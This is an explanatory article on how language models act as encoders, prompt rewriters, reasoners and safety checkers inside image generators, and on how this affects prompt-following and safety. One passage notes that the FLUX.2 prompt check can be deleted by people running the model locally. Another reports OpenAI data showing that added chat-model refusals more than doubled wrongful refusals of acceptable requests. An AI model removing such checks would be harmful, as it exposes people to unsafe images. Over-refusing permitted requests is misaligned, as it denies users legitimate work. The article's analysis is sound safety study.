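# Language Models Inside Image Generators: Effects on Instruction-Following and Safety

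## How an image generator uses a language model

An image generator, or text-to-image system, turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. The first widely used ones, around 2022, processed the prompt with a small text model before drawing the picture. Most current ones use a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. This model may rewrite the prompt, convert it into numbers, write out reasoning before the drawing starts, or determine whether the picture may be drawn at all. A second neural network draws the picture.

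The language model has learned from an enormous amount of text, and usually also from chat training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The drawing network has learned from captioned pictures. Either network could contribute to an accurate picture, a stereotyped face or a gory scene, and the user sees only the result. Many of the language models in these systems also accept pictures as input, which makes them vision-language models (VLMs). Here, "language component" means whichever language model or VLM an image system uses to handle a request.

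### The parts

*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) splits a typical system into a text encoder, a generator and a variational autoencoder (VAE).

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers call the set of vectors the conditioning, and it is the generator's only source of information about the prompt.

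From here on, "generator" means only the network that produces the picture from the conditioning, which in current systems is usually a diffusion transformer. Working directly on pixels would be slow, so the VAE compresses the image. The VAE plays no part in interpreting the prompt. In Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the VAE stores 16 numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, where the original has 192. The generator works on this compressed version, called the latent, and the VAE expands the finished latent back into pixels.

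The language model can be smaller or larger than the network that generates the image. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter language model feeding a 20-billion-parameter generator. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), a 5-billion-parameter generator takes its conditioning from Qwen3.5-9B, a language model nearly twice its size. Both teams froze the language model while training the generator, so the language model retains whatever it learned in earlier training.

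### From noise to a picture

Training comes first. The developers take a captioned picture, compress it to a latent x₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two in a proportion σ between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

The mixture z is the clean picture x₀ at σ = 0 and pure noise ε at σ = 1. The generator receives z, σ and the caption's conditioning c. Training brings its output, v(z, σ, c), as close as possible to ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. This is called flow matching. Older diffusion models estimated the noise ε itself, which gives the same information.

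Drawing runs the process backwards. The system starts from pure noise, computes v, and moves to a slightly lower noise level σ′:

z′ = z + (σ′ − σ)·v(z, σ, c)

Because σ′ is smaller than σ, each step removes a little noise and adds a little of the image. Sampling reaches σ = 0 after a few to several dozen steps, and the VAE then decodes the result into pixels.

The conditioning matters a great deal in the first step, because pure noise contains no trace of a picture. The output with the lowest training error therefore points toward an average of all the training pictures that fit the conditioning. If the prompt is "a cherry tree in winter" but the vectors convey little more than "cherry tree", that average is probably pinkish, since people mostly photograph cherry trees in bloom. Later steps start from a half-formed picture and mainly refine it.

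The text vectors condition the image through attention, a calculation that lets one set of vectors take information from another. *SPQR* (2025) describes how this works in the Stable Diffusion family. Each region of the emerging image produces a query, which the system compares with a key from every text vector. The region then takes in a weighted mixture of the text vectors, with the best matches weighted most heavily. Many newer generators instead put text and image into a single sequence. In MOSS-Image, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096 image tokens, the prompt can add as many as 4,096 text tokens, and the same network processes them all together.

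Most systems also exaggerate the prompt's effect. They compute v once with the prompt and once without it, and multiply the difference by a guidance factor. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, fixed this factor at 7.0 in all their runs because it could affect how well pictures matched their prompts, perhaps more than the choice of text encoder did. Anyone comparing two systems has to account for settings like this one before attributing a difference to the language model.

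### From CLIP to chat models

Diffusion models displaced generative adversarial networks, which made realistic pictures but were unstable to train and hard to control. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) credits much of the realism and variety of DALL-E and Stable Diffusion to text encoders like CLIP. OpenAI had trained CLIP on pictures and their captions so that a picture and its own caption would get similar vectors, which made it a natural choice for connecting text to images. The version that Wang and colleagues tested was small, with 354 million parameters, and CLIP took in at most 77 tokens, so long descriptions did not fit.

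T5, a Google language model trained only on text, came next. In 2022, Google found with its Imagen generator that vectors from such a model could steer image generation despite this text-only training, and that a larger language model gave better pictures. Other developers found that CLIP and T5 complement each other, and FLUX.1, a well-known open generator from 2024, uses both.

Neither CLIP nor T5 is a chatbot. Chatbots use "decoder-only" models, which produce text one token at a time, each token depending on everything before it. Research money moved to these models and development of the T5 line slowed, so image developers had a choice between an ageing encoder and a fast-improving alternative. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) studies generators with both older and newer encoders: two FLUX.1 models with CLIP and T5, Qwen-Image with the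 VLM Qwen2.5-VL, and Z-Image-Turbo with the language model Qwen3.

Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as its encoder. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model joined to a vision encoder, which cuts a picture into small patches, and a merger, which combines neighbouring patches into units the language model can process alongside words. The Qwen-Image developers gave three reasons for choosing it: its training had already aligned language with pictures, it had lost little of its language skill in the process, and it accepts pictures, so the same encoder can handle requests to edit photographs. However, a newer encoder does not automatically produce better pictures, and the way the developers extract the vectors matters a good deal.

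### Four jobs

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the basic arrangement as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads

x = g(f(u; s), noise)

Here u is the user's prompt, f is the encoder, g is the generator, x is the picture, and s is the default instruction, a fixed text that the developer places before every prompt and that users normally don't see. In Qwen-Image, it begins "Describe the image by detailing the color, quantity, text, shape, size, texture".

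**Encoder.** The encoder is the f in the formula, and it passes vectors to the generator. The language model processes the instruction and the prompt in one pass, and the system collects its hidden states, the internal vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. *i1* (2026), an openly documented text-to-image model, includes a trial of Qwen-Image's method, which discards the instruction's hidden states after this pass and keeps the prompt's. The instruction, s, still affects the prompt vectors, because in a decoder-only model each token's hidden state depends on that token and the ones before it. In "a cherry tree in winter", the vector for "winter" can therefore reflect the tree, but the vector for "tree" cannot reflect the season.

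The cherry tree example comes from Abdulrahman and colleagues. They gave the plain prompt to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and it generated spring blossoms. Two other models also failed on this prompt.

**Reviser.** A language model can rewrite the prompt before the encoder receives it. If r is the reviser, the formula becomes x = g(f(r(u); s), noise). The reviser outputs words, which the encoder then turns into vectors, so a request may pass through two language models in a row. Abdulrahman and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B, a VLM, as the reviser. It rewrote the prompt to include "bare branches without leaves, covered in light snow", add a pale sky, and explicitly rule out blossoms. With this text, the same unaltered generator drew a winter tree, so it had already been able to draw one.

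Commercial services routinely rewrite prompts with a language model. OpenAI states that its main chat model automatically revises prompts when it calls the image tool, and Microsoft warns that its rewriting of DALL-E 3 requests varies from run to run. This variation adds a second source of randomness, so using the same noise no longer guarantees the same picture. However, a rewritten prompt is ordinary text, so outsiders can read it if the developer discloses it, which isn't possible with hidden states.

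Revising and encoding are less separate than the formulas suggest. Abdulrahman and colleagues took the words that the rewrite had added ("bare", "snow-covered", "branches") and recorded the vectors that the encoder computes for them. They then trained the encoder to produce similar vectors in spare positions after the plain prompt, and to steer the frozen generator as the full rewrite would. After this training, the plain prompt produced a winter tree without any model writing about bare branches during generation. Much of what a reviser contributes can therefore be passed to the generator as vectors, which people can't inspect by reading.

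**Author of reasoning in a unified model.** A unified model produces both text and images. *Pixel is All You Need* (Chu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designs that run one transformer over text and image tokens from designs with separate encoders or specialised sub-networks for understanding and for drawing. GPT-4o is an early commercial example. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes its image generation as "embedded natively" in the model. Many unified models can write text before they draw. For the cherry tree, this text might note that cherry trees lose their leaves in autumn, so the branches should be bare. If t is this text, the formula becomes x = g(f(u, t; s), noise). The drawing part receives vectors, as it would from a separate encoder, but these vectors now represent the model's own words as well as the user's. If the model skips the text, t is empty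 and the language side acts as an encoder.

**Checker.** In the last job, a language model or VLM examines the request, any uploaded image or the finished picture, and the system goes ahead or stops depending on the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks at several points. A language model applies policy before the request goes to the image model, and a second model, trained to reason about safety, monitors the inputs and then the output. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ready-made checkers that developers built by further training general models. They include LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, which started as VLMs, and Llama Guard 4, a cut-down version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The cherry tree request passes any of these checks, and the picture is the same as it would have been without them.

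One product can combine all four jobs, which makes faults hard to trace. Suppose a user asks for a cherry tree in winter and the service returns one in full bloom. The reviser may have added blossoms or failed to exclude them. The encoder may have produced vectors that barely represent winter, perhaps because of the default instruction. Or the vectors may have been adequate, and the generator drew the kind of cherry tree most common in its training data. Any of these parts could also be responsible for a good picture, a row of engineers who are all men, or an image that should never have appeared. The picture alone doesn't show which part caused the result, so finding the cause requires changing one part while holding the others fixed and comparing the images.

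### Refusing in words and supplying vectors

When an image generator uses a chat model only to encode prompts, there is little reason to expect the generator to turn down requests for violent or sexual material, even if the chat model reliably does so in conversation.

A chat model refuses by opening its reply with words such as "I cannot", and the rest follows from that opening. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models with and without safety training and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply. Even a model without safety training is likely to continue harmlessly if someone starts its answer with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training mostly changes the beginning because the later words of a refusal are easy to predict once the opening is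 in place, which leaves little to correct.

A language model used as an encoder does not write a reply. According to *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026), the editing version of Qwen-Image runs the instruction and the source picture through Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a single pass, then sends the last layer's hidden states to the diffusion model without using them to predict a next word. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that in tests the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working as a chat model, refused 90.7% of harmful plain-text requests. We can't use that figure to estimate how often Qwen-Image declines to draw, because the encoder has no opportunity to refuse when it passes hidden states to the generator.

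Even without a written refusal, the language model's hidden states contain information about harm that could reach the generator. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) extracts a "refusal direction" by averaging the hidden states of requests that a model refuses and subtracting the average for requests that it accepts. Both averages are taken at the last token of the input, the marker after which the reply would begin. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found the model's assessment of safety concentrated at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Qwen-Image's template ends with such a marker, so the encoder computes a hidden state there, but a pipeline that keeps only the prompt's own positions discards it. If a pipeline does pass it along, the generator receives one more vector among many, and training on captioned pictures has never linked any vector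 with producing no picture. The steps from noise down to σ = 0 produce a picture whatever the conditioning.

This argument rests on how the parts work, and the signal could still alter the picture in smaller ways. Deliberate changes to the vectors can alter it. Poppi and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden states of matched safe and unsafe prompts (such as a man lying still on a pavement at night and a bloodied corpse in the same place) and added it, at an adjustable strength, to the vectors passed to the generator. As they raised the strength, the unsafe content faded but the composition of the scene stayed the same. The user still gets a picture, but a milder one, whereas a chat model's refusal produces none.

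The language component can still refuse in words wherever the system acts on text it writes. A checker can output "no", a unified model can decline in the text it produces before drawing, and a reviser can soften a prompt or decline to pass it on. Abdulrahman and colleagues warn that their encoder imitates only the rewriting it was trained on, so an operator who had relied on the rewriter as a safety filter and removed it to save time would need another safeguard.

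## What developers disclose about the language model's role

Anyone who downloads an open image model can find out which language model it uses, what fixed text surrounds the prompt, and which hidden states reach the generator. OpenAI and Google publish much less about how their systems work internally. They mainly document which settings customers can change and which requests the service blocks.

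### Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image wraps every prompt in a chat template, the fixed format in which chat models receive a conversation, before passing it to its encoder. The template contains a default instruction, then the user's words, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the default instruction for text-to-image requests asks for a description that includes colours, shapes, textures and the "spatial relationships of the objects and background".

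The Qwen team wanted this instruction to guide Qwen2.5-VL towards a more refined representation of the request. The encoder generates no text, but the instruction probably works by changing the words it is prepared to generate. A chat model uses its last hidden states to predict the next words, and describing a picture takes more information about colours and positions than chatting about cherry trees. The gain may be small, though. In *i1*, this kind of instruction improved scores only slightly when tested on Qwen3-VL encoders.

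*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image's generator receives the hidden states of both the prompt and the template tokens that follow it, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. These template tokens are the same for every request, but their hidden states differ because they can reflect the whole prompt.

These trailing positions include the place where *Any-Depth Alignment* found a chat model's assessment of harm concentrated, so some of that information may reach Qwen-Image's generator.

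Qwen-Image gives its generator the output of only the last of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers. The generator depends on that layer because it was trained on no other layer's vectors. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that feeding the generator hidden states from earlier layers fails. Other developers use different layers. For example, the video generator HunyuanVideo-1.5 takes its conditioning from the third-to-last layer.

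*Beyond Text Prompts* also tested having Qwen-Image's VLM reason in words before image generation. The VLM normally serves only as an encoder and writes no text. In this test, it was given a page of visual instructions, wrote out its reasoning about the page, and then processed the page and the reasoning together in one further pass. The generator received the resulting vectors for both.

The VLM's influence on the generator began during training. The Qwen team collected billions of images paired with text and had a captioning model such as Qwen2.5-VL write new descriptions for many of them. The generator therefore learned to match words to images partly from how a language model describes pictures. Replacing the encoder in the finished system would not remove this influence.

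Captioning models sometimes refuse to describe a picture. The team's filters remove such failures, and it gives "Sorry, I cannot provide a caption for this image" as an example. This makes the generator less likely to learn to associate refusals with pictures of any kind. A separate filter, at the first stage of training, removes sexual, violent and otherwise offensive pictures.

### Why a photograph takes two routes

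Qwen-Image has another default instruction for image edits, such as when a user uploads a photograph of a cherry tree in bloom and asks for a winter version. The VLM is told to describe the picture's main features and then "explain how the user's text instruction should alter or modify the image". The instruction ends with a request for a new image that stays consistent with the original where appropriate.

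The photograph enters the system twice. Qwen2.5-VL processes it together with the user's words, and the results go to the generator as part of the text conditioning. The VAE separately compresses the photograph into a latent. The generator receives this latent alongside the noisy latent that will become the new picture, and a position code marks the two as different frames.

Qwen2.5-VL was trained to answer questions about pictures, so its vectors are good at representing that the pink patches are blossoms and that winter means removing them. That training did little to make them keep the exact pattern of the bark. The VAE was trained to reproduce pictures, so its latent holds the bark in the right place, but nothing in its training links the pink patches to a season. The Qwen team says it observed that the VLM's vectors improved instruction-following and that adding the VAE's latent improved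 fidelity to the user's picture, but it gives no figures.

Other developers divide the work similarly. In *From Dense Prediction to Visual Editing* (2026), a frozen Qwen2.5-VL receives only thumbnails of the pictures. A thumbnail is enough to identify the object the user wants to insert or change, and the VAE's latents supply what the generator has to copy.

*WeMMU* (2025) tested whether a VLM could supply the fine detail alone. Its developers first retrained the vision encoder inside the VLM, which gave near-perfect reconstructions. But when they then trained for editing, training with Qwen2.5-VL collapsed under every setting they tried. The same training with a much smaller VLM did not collapse. They then added a frozen VAE and found that a simple, direct connection from it to the generator worked best. These results are better evidence for the two routes than the Qwen team's remark, because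 *WeMMU* compares alternatives.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different arrangement. A frozen Qwen3-VL processes the photograph and the instruction together. The system then keeps the VLM's vectors for the text but replaces its vectors for the photograph with the VAE's latent. The text vectors can still carry some of what the VLM detected in the photograph. If the photograph comes before the instruction, as it does in the original Qwen-Image template, the vectors for "make it winter" reflect the tree.

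### The Prompt Enhancer

Qwen-Image-2.0 also has a reviser, the Prompt Enhancer, which the Qwen team built from the language model Qwen3.5-9B. To create its training data, the team took detailed descriptions of pictures and deliberately made them worse, for example by removing details about the lighting and background or by making the wording more colloquial. Each degraded description stood in for a user's prompt, and the enhancer was trained to turn it back into the original. It was also trained to produce a chain of reasoning for each rewrite, which the team created by reversing the list of changes.

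The developers then trained the enhancer with reinforcement learning. The enhancer wrote several candidate prompts, and a frozen generator produced an image from each. A multimodal language model scored the images for consistency and attractiveness, and rule-based checks scored the text of the prompts. Training favoured the prompts with high scores.

One of the team's examples asks for a partly filled 4×4 sudoku grid with three empty cells. Drawing it correctly requires a valid arrangement of numbers, which a language model can work out in text before the generator starts. Supplying missing details could be less welcome for a prompt such as "a nurse at work", where they include the nurse's age, gender and ethnicity. An enhancer that fills these in will tend to choose details that were common in its training descriptions or rated highly by the scoring model.

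The Qwen team reports that the enhancer consistently improves quality, prompt-following and reasoning, and illustrates this with pairs of pictures. Selected pairs can show that a rewrite can help, but not how often it does, or how often it replaces something the user wanted.

Alibaba lets developers turn off prompt rewriting in its hosted Qwen-Image service. The programming interface (API) has a setting called prompt_extend, which is on by default. When it is set to false, the service uses the prompt as the developer wrote it. This kind of setting is also useful for research, because outsiders can run the same prompt with and without rewriting.

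### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) announced the successor to FLUX.1, including an open 32-billion-parameter version, FLUX.2 [dev]. FLUX.2 replaces FLUX.1's CLIP and T5 with a 24-billion-parameter VLM from Mistral. Black Forest Labs credits the VLM with "real world knowledge and contextual understanding" and the generator with handling spatial relationships, material properties and the logic of composition.

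That division seems inconsistent with Qwen-Image's default instruction, which includes spatial relationships in what the language model should describe. Both descriptions could be partly right, because an encoder has to represent that a cup is left of a plate and a generator has to put it there. A failure at either step gives the same wrong picture.

The released code for FLUX.2 [dev] takes hidden states from Mistral after the 10th, 20th and 30th of its 40 layers and joins them end to end, so each token reaches the generator as 15,360 numbers, three times as many as a single layer would supply. The final layers of a language model specialise in choosing the next word, which may be why the developers left them out. The code also includes a default instruction for the model to give structured responses about objects, their attributes and their actions, without speculating.

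The same VLM can also revise the prompt through an optional setting called prompt upsampling. It writes a longer, more specific version, then encodes that version for the generator. Users of the downloadable model can leave the setting off, in which case the VLM encodes their original wording.

Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.2 has substantially better prompt adherence and world knowledge, but the company changed the encoder and the generator and retrained the VAE in the same release. Customers can therefore compare FLUX.1 with FLUX.2 to choose a product, but the comparison doesn't isolate the Mistral model's contribution.

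### Revision and planning at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announces the company's newest image system, released on November 4, and reports that people generate 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API. At that scale, the default settings determine how a very large number of images look.

Developers can use OpenAI's image models in two ways, which OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes for the slightly older 2.5 models. The Image API sends a request directly to the image model. The Responses API sends it first to a mainline model, one of OpenAI's general chat models, which determines when to create a picture, whether to edit an existing one, and what prompt to send to the image model.

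In OpenAI's example of such a revision, the user asks for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter. It also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the picture has a warm, heartwarming style.

The API returns the revised prompt in a field named revised_prompt, so a developer can compare it with the original. People using an app built on the API see the revision only if the developer displays it. The tool's listed options cover size, quality, file format, compression, background, and whether to generate or edit an image, and none turns revision off. A developer can avoid the chat model's rewriting by calling the Image API instead, but then loses the conversational features. Audits of commercial systems have measured how much such revision changes the images.

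OpenAI has also added a "thinking mode" that reasons before drawing. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says this mode can search the web, plan a picture from a basic prompt, and produce several images from a single request. Users choose whether to turn it on, according to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*. When it searches the web, the picture can depend on pages that neither the user nor the app's developer has seen.

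OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a setting for Images 2.6 called complexity, which controls how much the model "plans before rendering". The setting can be low, medium or high (the default), but there is no "none". The new models also don't support the option to request a summary of a model's reasoning, so customers can reduce the planning but can't read it. It is unclear from the word "plans" whether the plan consists of text.

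OpenAI illustrates the setting with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship. At low complexity, the trophy has a crown on it. At medium complexity, it has a laurel wreath, and crests appear on the shirts. At high complexity, a banner moves from in front of the team to the stands, leaving the players in the foreground. OpenAI made only one image per level, and random noise alone changes a composition, so a fair test would need many images at each level to show whether these changes come from planning, as they appear to. OpenAI also says in the guide that planning may make little visible difference when the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style. This is plausible, since such a prompt leaves fewer decisions to the model.

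Google's current image models belong to its Gemini family and are nicknamed Nano Banana. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies the 2026 version, Nano Banana 2, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. For Gemini 3 Pro Image, from late 2025, Google's developer documentation described a thinking step that developers could not disable, although they could read the thoughts it produced. By contrast, OpenAI's Images 2.6 lets developers adjust the planning but hides it from them. Google's older Imagen generators offered prompt rewriting by a language model, which developers could switch off.

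Reading the thoughts or the revised prompt helps locate some faults but not others. If "an engineer" becomes "a male engineer" in the revised prompt, the fault lies in the rewriting. If the revised prompt still reads "an engineer" and every picture shows a man, the cause is later, in the encoder or the generator, and the published text doesn't help narrow it down further.

### Safety layers

Developers can reduce unsafe pictures by changing the training data, training the finished model further, checking requests, and checking results. Only some of these measures involve a language model.

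According to Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.2 [dev], the company filtered sexual material and known child sexual abuse images out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to resist misuse. It also supplies filters for prompts and images, and the licence requires users to apply filters or review results by hand.

In the released code, the Mistral VLM that encodes the prompt also filters it, answering yes or no to whether the prompt raises problems with copyright or public figures. People who run the image model on their own computers can delete this check and still generate pictures, because the encoding doesn't depend on it. The effects of data filtering and fine-tuning are harder to remove because they are in the model's weights.

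Google's model cards for the Gemini family list data filtering, several kinds of safety training and product-level filters, mostly in general terms.

According to OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, the company filters its training data, partly with safety classifiers that target explicit material. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against policy and can refuse it. A second, multimodal model, trained to reason about the intent of a prompt, then checks all text and pictures going into the image model, and later checks the finished picture.

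OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the results as percentages of all test prompts.

| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

Sunburst is the larger model, and Flare is the faster one. Because the prompts were deliberately hard, the last column doesn't measure how often ordinary users see unsafe pictures. None of the differences from Images 2.0 in that column is statistically significant.

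The balance between safe images and blocks varies widely by subject. For sexual content, Sunburst's system blocked 89.1% of the test prompts and produced a safe picture for 10.4%. For violence and gore, it blocked 16.3% and produced a safe picture for 83.1%. Protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on the checkers. The share of safe pictures for violence may be high because the image model learned to draw milder scenes, because a reviser softened the prompts, or because many prompts failed to elicit gore. The table does not separate these cases, nor does it separate requests that the first language model refused from pictures that the monitor caught at the end.

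Some categories appear to contain few prompts. For extremism, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both newer models. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the improvement would be a single image. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, the newest system, so the 2.5 figures should not be treated as results for it.

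OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation comes closer to measuring what a chat model adds to safety, because it compares results before and after adding refusals by the chat model. The refusals cut the share of unsafe results by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that were wrongly refused, from 5.9% to 14.4%. Whether the safety gain justifies the extra refusals depends on how harmful the prevented pictures were and how many ordinary requests the service receives, which the percentages don't measure. OpenAI has since replaced that system, but the comparison is still informative because it changes only one safeguard and reports its effect on both unsafe results and wrongful refusals.

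### Design and measured effect

Developers' documents rarely include comparisons like that one. Technical reports usually compare complete systems, which differ in training data, size and later fine-tuning as well as in their language models.

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* lists GenEval scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.66 for FLUX.1 [dev]. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The same table has a second entry for Qwen-Image, after reinforcement learning that trained the generator and left the language model frozen. The overall score rose to 0.91, and the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.76 to 0.87. Training the generator alone can therefore clearly improve instruction-following, and some of the gap between Qwen-Image and FLUX.1 may also come from generator training rather than from Qwen-Image's newer language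 model.

Another table in the report compares BAGEL, an open unified model, with and without a step in which the model writes out its reasoning before it draws. On English prompts, reasoning raised BAGEL's score for matching the prompt from 0.769 to 0.793, but lowered its score for rendering text in the picture from 0.244 to 0.020 and its score for diversity from 0.251 to 0.209. The table includes no explanation, and one model is weak evidence, but the results suggest that reasoning in words can damage some abilities while it helps others.

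*Mamoda2.5* (2026), a report on a unified model for generation and editing, goes further by isolating the effect of the encoder. Its developers trained four versions from scratch with the same data, settings and computing budget, pairing each of two encoders with each of two ways of connecting it to the generator. The encoders were the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B and umT5, a multilingual text-only model. One connection method uses cross-attention to bring information from the text into the picture. The other, in-context conditioning, puts text and picture in a single sequence.

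The VLM did worse than umT5 with cross-attention but better with a single sequence. Switching to a single sequence raised the VLM's GenEval score from 65.52 to 68.50 on a scale of 100, but umT5's by only 0.63 points. The developers concluded that the connection mattered more than the choice of encoder. A product announcement that names only the language model therefore omits how it is connected, which can determine whether the language model helps.

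Developers may know more about the sources of faults than they publish. The Qwen team has an automated system that sorts Qwen-Image-2.0's failures by probable cause. It sends knowledge gaps back to the training data and alignment problems to reinforcement learning. If the generator has the necessary ability but the prompt was unclear or the system misunderstood it, the case goes to the Prompt Enhancer. The team describes this procedure but doesn't give the number of failures in each category, which would be direct evidence about which faults come from the language model.

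## Experiments that change the text encoder

Qwen-Image, which uses a vision-language model as its text encoder, outscores FLUX.1 [dev] on GenEval, 0.87 to 0.66. But the products differ in other ways that could matter just as much, so the scores don't show that a vision-language model makes the better encoder. Caption length produced a larger gap in *i1*, which trained several versions of one small generator on the same pictures with the same encoder and changed only the length of the captions. On GenEval's short prompts, the version trained on short captions scored 0.47 and the version trained on long ones scored 0.17.

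Outsiders can't correct for such differences, because the leading developers rarely publish their training data or full training recipes. To isolate the encoder's effect, researchers can train one generator design several times from scratch, each time with a different encoder, or freeze a finished generator and retrain only the encoder.

### Twelve encoders with one training recipe

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained 27 generators with 12 encoders. The encoders were CLIP, T5-XXL (a large version of T5), seven open decoder-only language models, and three language models that other teams had fine-tuned to produce vectors for tasks such as text search. Every generator used the Stable Diffusion 2 design, with about 870 million parameters, and trained on the same 46 million captioned pictures for 800,000 steps. The encoders stayed frozen. Besides the encoder, the generators differed only in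 a thin layer that converts the encoder's vectors to a common length. Each run took about a week on 32 GPUs, which helps explain why such experiments are uncommon.

After training, each generator produced images for the 1,600 prompts in GenAI-Bench, a benchmark whose prompts are labeled by the skills they require, such as counting or negation. GPT-4o scored how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 1. Repeating the image generation and scoring changed the results by at most about 0.004.

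| Encoder | Last layer only | Normalised average of all layers |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.710 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | 0.769 |

With only the last layer, the usual method at the time, all seven general language models did worse than T5. Most of the gap came from prompts that require some logic. On prompts that compare objects, T5 scored 0.717 and Mistral 0.556. One such prompt describes a vine of yellow tomatoes on which only the largest is red, and the generator using Mistral's last layer coloured several red.

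The last layers, which are geared toward predicting the next word, may lose information that a picture needs. Mistral's 15th layer, about halfway up, scored 0.725, the second-to-last scored 0.710 and the last scored 0.675. The input layer, which represents each word separately, scored only 0.375. No single Mistral layer tested reached T5's score.

They then combined the layers. If h₁ to h_L are a token's hidden states at the L layers, the generator receives

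c = (norm(h₁) + norm(h₂) + … + norm(h_L)) / L

where "norm" rescales each vector to a standard size. The rescaling matters because hidden states tend to grow from layer to layer, so the late layers would dominate a plain average. For Mistral, a plain average gave 0.731 and the normalised one 0.769.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most language models beat T5 when their layers are averaged. This holds when T5 uses only its last layer, but T5 also improves slightly with averaging. When every encoder uses averaging, Mistral beats T5 by 0.022 and Gemma2 beats it by 0.006, while Llama3 and Qwen2 score just below it. Averaging raised the scores of the four language models in the table by 0.043 to 0.094, so it mattered more than the choice among them.

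Larger language models did better, though the researchers tested this only with last-layer vectors. Going from 2 to 9 billion parameters raised Gemma2's score from 0.640 to 0.710, and going from 1.5 to 7 billion raised Qwen2's from 0.655 to 0.683. However, the larger Qwen2 was no better at handling negation, such as a prompt for an aquarium with no fish in it.

Chat training helped slightly in the only pair of models that tested it, raising Mistral-7B's score from 0.675 to 0.690. Fine-tuning models to produce the kind of vectors used in search had larger effects, in both directions. It raised Gemma2's score from 0.710 to 0.737 but lowered Qwen2's from 0.683 to 0.482. A language model's skill at other tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as an encoder.

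The small differences are uncertain because the 0.004 covers repeated drawing and scoring but not repeated training, which could move a score by more. The gaps also depend on the scoring model. With the test's original scorer instead of GPT-4o, Mistral's averaged vectors scored only slightly higher than last-layer T5, at 0.799 versus 0.795.

### Later encoder comparisons

The language models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer ones by training a 2-billion-parameter generator from scratch for each encoder. It also used GenAI-Bench, with scores out of 100. The multilingual text model umT5 scored 54.67. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder in Qwen-Image, scored 71.15 with its last layer and 75.51 with a normalised average across layers. Qwen-Image uses the last layer, so it may be getting less from its encoder than it could.

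Here the language models won easily even with the last layer alone, the reverse of the earlier result. They may be better models, and umT5 is not the same as T5-XXL. The way the encoder connects to the generator could also explain the difference. In *Mamoda2.5*, a VLM did worse than umT5 when cross-attention linked text to picture, but better when text and picture shared a single sequence. Both results fit that pattern, since Wang and colleagues used cross-attention and *GRAN-TED* used a single sequence.

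*GRAN-TED* also introduces a test that needs no images. The encoder is given a detailed caption, one true statement about it, and several false ones that differ only slightly. A small trained network combines each text's vectors into one, and the encoder passes if the true statement's vector is closest to the caption's. Across eight encoder set-ups, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.99 with the trained generators' GenAI-Bench scores. Without umT5, which scored far below the rest, the correlation is still about 0.96.

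On this test, chat training made no consistent difference. Larger models did better only when the researchers averaged the layers' outputs. Qwen3 chat models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 55.3, 55.8 and 57.0 with averaging, but 53.6, 53.6 and 53.2 with the last layer alone.

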